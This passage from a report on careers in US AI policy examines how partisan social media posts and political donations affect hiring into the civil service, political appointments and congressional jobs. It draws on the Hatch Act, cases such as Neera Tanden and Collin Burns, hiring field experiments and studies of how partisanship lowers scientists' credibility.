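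The administration denies that this is the purpose. Under Trump's January 2025 order, people in these positions need not personally or politically support the president, but must carry out the administration's policies faithfully. That assurance is hard to enforce, because Section 2302 doesn't cover positions exempted from the normal hiring system for their policy-making character. The new rule instead requires each agency to ban political discrimination itself, so someone dismissed over an old post would have to complain to the agency that dismissed them, or try a constitutional claim in court. Career jobs with real influence over AI policy are the kind the schedule is meant to cover.

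New employees are also at risk in ordinary jobs, because they have weaker protection during their probationary period. *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (Wagner, 2026) reports on seven former employees of the Environmental Protection Agency who signed an open "declaration of dissent" in their personal capacities. They say the agency fired them rather than other signatories because the seven had fewer protections. Their claim is unproven, and they signed while employed there, which is riskier than writing something before applying. But a letter criticising how an agency does its work is closer to policy writing than to partisan writing, so avoiding party insults would not have protected them.

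### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act limits what federal employees may do for or against parties and candidates. They may not do any of this on duty or in a government building, use their official position to influence an election, or run for partisan office. They also may not ask for political donations, even off duty from a personal account. Most civil servants may otherwise post partisan opinions on their own time.

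Career members of the Senior Executive Service and staff of some security bodies, including the CIA and the National Security Council, face stricter limits. They can express a personal view of a candidate off duty, but they can't take an active part in a campaign, and reposting a candidate's or party's material counts as taking part. Criticising a president's policy without referring to an election is generally not political activity under the Hatch Act, though a manager may still dislike it.

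The Hatch Act doesn't apply to applicants. Until they start the job, they can volunteer for a campaign, ask friends to donate and post about it every day without violating the Act. It doesn't cover congressional staffers even after they are hired. They follow House or Senate ethics rules instead.

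## Whether partisan writing costs appointments, congressional jobs and trust from the other party

How much a partisan post hurts someone's chances of a political appointment or congressional job depends on whether the people hiring find it and how much they mind it. The public evidence is thin, consisting of one set of rough guesses, a few well-known cases and some experiments on private employers and the general public.

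### One attempt at numbers

*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, includes a quiz that uses guessed point values to score how well someone would fit into a Republican administration. For example, a person gets 3 points for being willing to work for Trump and 4 for having a security clearance. They lose half a point for public statements that "sound woke or anti-Trump" and that someone could dig up, and a full point for very woke or very anti-Trump statements that are very easy to find, such as in a newspaper.

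Donations lower the score far more. A $1,000 gift to Kamala Harris in 2024 lowers it by 5 points: 1 for giving to a Democrat as an adult, 2 because Harris was a presidential nominee, 1 for the amount and 1 because the gift was recent.

A hypothetical applicant, a 32-year-old American with a PhD and two years at a big AI lab, scores 13. She is reliable and productive, could probably get a clearance, would work for Trump and would get on with Republican colleagues, but she isn't a Republican and has no contacts in the party.

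| Her record | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing partisan | 0 | 13 |
| An anti-Trump post that someone could dig up | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| A very anti-Trump article that is easy to find | 1 | 12 |
| $1,000 to Kamala Harris in 2024 | 5 | 8 |

The quiz's threshold is 11 points, so she could have written either piece and stayed above it, but the donation puts her well below. If she had started at exactly 11, even the half-point post would have dropped her below the threshold.

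But the quiz doesn't estimate anyone's chance of being hired. It is for people who are not seriously considering a policy career, and it tells those who score 11 or more to avoid donating to Democrats in case they are needed in government. If people are seriously considering a policy career and would serve under Republicans, the post advises most of them not to donate at all.

The weights are guesses by someone who describes themselves as "a technical person, not a policy person" and who spoke to about seven people in policy. Some of those people also reviewed a draft, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether the same item was too strict or too lenient. The author calls the scoring "kind of silly" and notes that it adds some factors that multiply in reality. The deductions also apply only to Republican administrations, mostly Trump's, and there is no equivalent for someone who insulted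 Joe Biden and now wants to work for a Democrat.

The order of the deductions is easier to believe than their sizes. According to the post, the Presidential Personnel Office, which screens political appointees, looks at public statements but seems to care more about donations. Anyone can look up a federal donor by name, while old posts are harder to find. The author had heard that a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton kept someone out of a fairly important appointment years later, but gives no similar example involving a candidate's writing. The gap may be narrowing, since AI tools make it much easier to read through a candidate's old posts.

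For civil service jobs, the author estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes getting hired about 20% harder, but hardly matters for technical jobs outside leadership. There is no such estimate for posts. If a post matters at most a fifth as much as a donation, as in the quiz, it would make getting hired at most a few per cent harder, but this is a guess based on the donation estimate, which is itself a guess.

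Many readers interested in AI policy should probably worry more about other deductions. A person loses one point for being publicly associated with AI safety or effective altruism, another for having worked at a strongly associated institution, and a third if that institution is known for predicting doom. The author thinks these associations might currently be a bigger barrier to government work than party affiliation, and says the same was true under Biden.

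### Burns, Krishnan and Tanden

Collin Burns's case fits that warning. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company that February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

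MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign. A Commerce Department official put it more mildly, telling Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction and thanking Burns for his willingness to serve. If the reason was his past work at Anthropic, keeping quiet online wouldn't have helped him, because he would still have worked there.

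The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has had no permanent leader since. Someone who had censored themselves for ten years to stay eligible for that job might have held it for only three months.

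When Trump named Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI in 2024, Krishnan's support for skilled immigration caused a controversy on the right, but he still took the job. *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026) reports that he was instrumental in writing the December 2025 executive order that limited state regulation of AI, and that he joined American delegations to summits in France and India. He left at the end of June 2026, and the Miami Herald's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* reports that he gave no reason.

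People on the president's own side attacked Krishnan for arguing for skilled immigration, which this report counts as policy writing, so avoiding party insults wouldn't have protected him. He kept his appointment, but he had been a partner at a large venture capital firm and had advised Elon Musk on running Twitter. A 25-year-old applying for a junior appointment would have fewer people to speak up for them.

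Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, campaigns against officials she considers disloyal to Trump, including people who once disparaged him. ABC News counted at least 15 people across six agencies who were fired or had their nominations withdrawn partly because of her campaigns. Criticism of a president can therefore be used against someone long after they wrote it. But Loomer also targets people for having served under Biden, so we can't attribute all 15 cases to things people said.

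Neera Tanden, Biden's nominee for budget director, is the best-documented case of someone losing a job over partisan posts. When Biden chose her in late 2020, she led the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, and had spent years insulting senators on Twitter. She had called Mitch McConnell "Voldemort" and written that vampires had more heart than Ted Cruz. She deleted more than a thousand tweets and apologised at her hearings.

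The Senate was split 50–50. When Joe Manchin, a Democrat, said he would vote against Neera Tanden's nomination because of her partisan statements, she needed a Republican vote, and she had been rude about some of the Republicans most likely to support her. She withdrew in March 2021. Besides her tweets, senators had also questioned her think tank's corporate donors. With a few more Democrats in the Senate, she would probably have been confirmed despite her tweets.

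Two months later Biden made her a senior adviser, and in 2023 he put her in charge of the Domestic Policy Council. Neither job needed a Senate vote. Her posts had kept her out of a job over which the other party had a say, but her own party was still willing to hire her. According to the donation post, about 1,300 political appointees need Senate confirmation, mostly the top officials of agencies.

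### Congressional aides who post

Congress has no general rule on what aides may post on their own accounts. Each office sets its own expectations, according to Roll Call's *Influencer or Hill staffer*. An applicant therefore can't look up the standard in advance, and a post that amuses one chief of staff could put off another.

Beverly Hart, who worked for House Democrats for five years and now has more than 29,000 TikTok followers, started posting only once she had decided to leave. Her early videos were lighthearted and grew out of a game of guessing strangers' parties from their clothes with colleagues, but she thinks posting while she was employed could have affected her job. She was a 28-year-old legislative director, already struggling to be taken seriously, and decided not to risk it. She advises aides who post to tell their office's communications team and never name their boss.

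Other Democratic aides think the norms are loosening. Michael Suchecki of the Congressional Progressive Staff Association wants offices to let aides keep a personal account separate from their official one, as members of Congress do. An anonymous staffer told Roll Call that Congress has come to value people who communicate well, and that a newer type of aide may be more online and make fewer contacts in the other party. If so, posting could help aides rise in their own party but make it harder for them to write bills with the other party.

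All of this concerns people who already have jobs, nearly all of them Democrats, and Roll Call doesn't describe any applicant rejected over a post. Hart's caution is also about attracting any attention, since guessing people's parties from their backpacks isn't really partisan writing. Her experience supports keeping a low profile more than it supports a rule against criticising the other party.

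### Experiments on hiring

To learn how often employers overlook a post, researchers can show them similar applicants with different political records. Individual cases aren't enough to tell, because nobody reports on the posts that made no difference.

In *Social Media and Political Affiliation* (2025), Youngjin Kwon and colleagues asked 377 working professionals to rate applicants for an entry-level job. The raters saw job-relevant information, such as an internship, and each applicant's Facebook or Twitter posts about immigration. The posts changed how similar to the applicant the raters felt, how much they liked the applicant and how hireable they thought the applicant was. The posts influenced the ratings more than the job-relevant information did, and the platform made no difference.

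In *Engaging with Hot-Button Issues on Social Media Can Harm Employability*, Kwon told Hollenbeck that posting about a polarising issue such as immigration lowered applicants' ratings even when they named no party, especially if the rater disagreed. Good grades and charity work didn't fully make up for it. Writing about policies instead of parties may therefore not protect an applicant. But immigration is one of the most divisive policy issues, and a post about the licensing threshold for chips would probably provoke much less feeling.

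Direct attacks seem to do more harm than a known difference in politics. PsyPost's *Political doxing in the hiring process* (2024) describes research on applicants whose politics someone else had exposed in order to hurt them. In the first study, 392 full-time workers with hiring experience read a job description and a résumé. One of the researchers said raters marked applicants down for having different politics from their own, and marked them down further when the leaked material was negative, such as a meme saying the applicant would rather vote for a potato than for a particular politician. The result supports the advice of career advisers, who have this kind of post in mind.

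The raters in both experiments knew they were in a study, and none of them had to work with the person they chose. Gift and Gift (2014), in *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, avoided these problems by applying for real jobs. Around the 2012 election, they sent 1,200 invented résumés in response to 400 advertisements for entry-level jobs in two counties, one strongly Republican and one strongly Democratic. Each employer received three résumés of similar quality. One mentioned work on John McCain's presidential campaign, one work on Barack Obama's, and one a trade organisation instead.

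In the Republican county, 17.1% of the non-partisan résumés got a positive reply, compared with 14.1% of the Democratic ones and 19.7% of the Republican ones. In the Democratic county, the figures were 9.6% for non-partisan résumés, 7.7% for Republican ones and 10.1% for Democratic ones. In both counties, résumés showing the opposing party got roughly a fifth fewer positive replies than non-partisan ones. When the two counties were pooled, this decrease was statistically significant, but the small increase for résumés that matched the county's party was not.

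These are small numbers. If the advertisements were split evenly between the counties, the penalty was about six replies in one and four in the other. All the invented applicants were college-educated men with names that most people would read as white. But a much larger Swedish experiment found something similar. *Political discrimination in hiring* (2026) reports on 11,461 invented applications sent after Sweden's 2022 election. Listing a party affiliation lowered the chance of a positive reply by about two percentage points, and applicants from both the left and the right were affected.

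Both field experiments tested party ties listed on a résumé rather than posts, which an employer has to look for. The results are most relevant to contractors and to think tanks without a party leaning, which hire much like other private employers. They are less relevant to the civil service, where political discrimination in hiring is illegal.

Gift and Gift's results are a poor guide to congressional offices. The owner of a shop or small firm doesn't need employees to share the owner's politics, but in a congressional office the right party on a résumé is a real advantage, and the wrong one probably reduces an applicant's replies by far more than a fifth.

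### Whether the other party trusts the writer

Someone who gets the job still has to persuade people in both parties. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025), a study of academics on Twitter, provides the closest evidence on this. It found that 44% of nearly 98,000 American academics had taken a side on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality at least once between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

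The researchers then showed a representative sample of 1,700 Americans profiles of invented scientists, using real tweets to convey each scientist's political leanings. Participants trusted the politically neutral scientists most. The table shows how much less they trusted each of the others than a neutral scientist.

| Scientist's apparent politics | Less credible by | People less willing to read their opinions by |
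|---|---|---|
| Strong Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderate Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strong Democrat | 11% | 10.7% |

Alabrese and colleagues got the same main results from a separate sample of 2,000 people. Being at a prestigious institution or in a senior position made a scientist more credible, but political affiliation mattered more than any other trait they tested.

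The averages understate how much trust partisan scientists lose from the other party. Democrats in the sample rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, so the 11% penalty for strong Democrats must come mostly from other respondents, who must have marked them down by considerably more. Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans to neutral scientists, but they lost some confidence in the most conservative ones. An AI researcher who posts as a committed Democrat may lose Republican readers without noticing any change among Democratic colleagues.

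A moderate Republican lost less than a quarter as much credibility as a strong Republican, which suggests that a few mild posts do much less harm than a feed full of angry ones.

In a further task, the researchers compared economists who shared research on politically charged topics with economists who shared research on other topics. Republicans found an economist less credible after seeing research that clashed with their views, even before they saw any sign of the economist's party. The loss of credibility was larger if the economist also gave a left-leaning signal and smaller if the signal was right-leaning. An expert whose findings are unwelcome to one party can't avoid all of this loss by staying out of party politics, but can avoid adding to it.

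The respondents were members of the public judging a stranger from a short profile. A Senate aide who has worked with an expert on three bills knows much more about them and would probably care less about their tweets. The results are more relevant to a first meeting, when the aide may know only what they found online. The researchers also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment found. People in Washington may overestimate the penalty too, though a scientist with a permanent university post has less to lose by being wrong about this than someone hoping for a political appointment.

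*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that opinions of AI scientists were less politicised than opinions of climate scientists, though more negative overall. An AI expert who writes only about AI would therefore probably lose less trust across party lines than a climate scientist who writes only about climate. An AI expert who also posts about abortion or immigration gives up much of that advantage, because Alabrese and colleagues used those topics, among others, to identify which political side academics were on.
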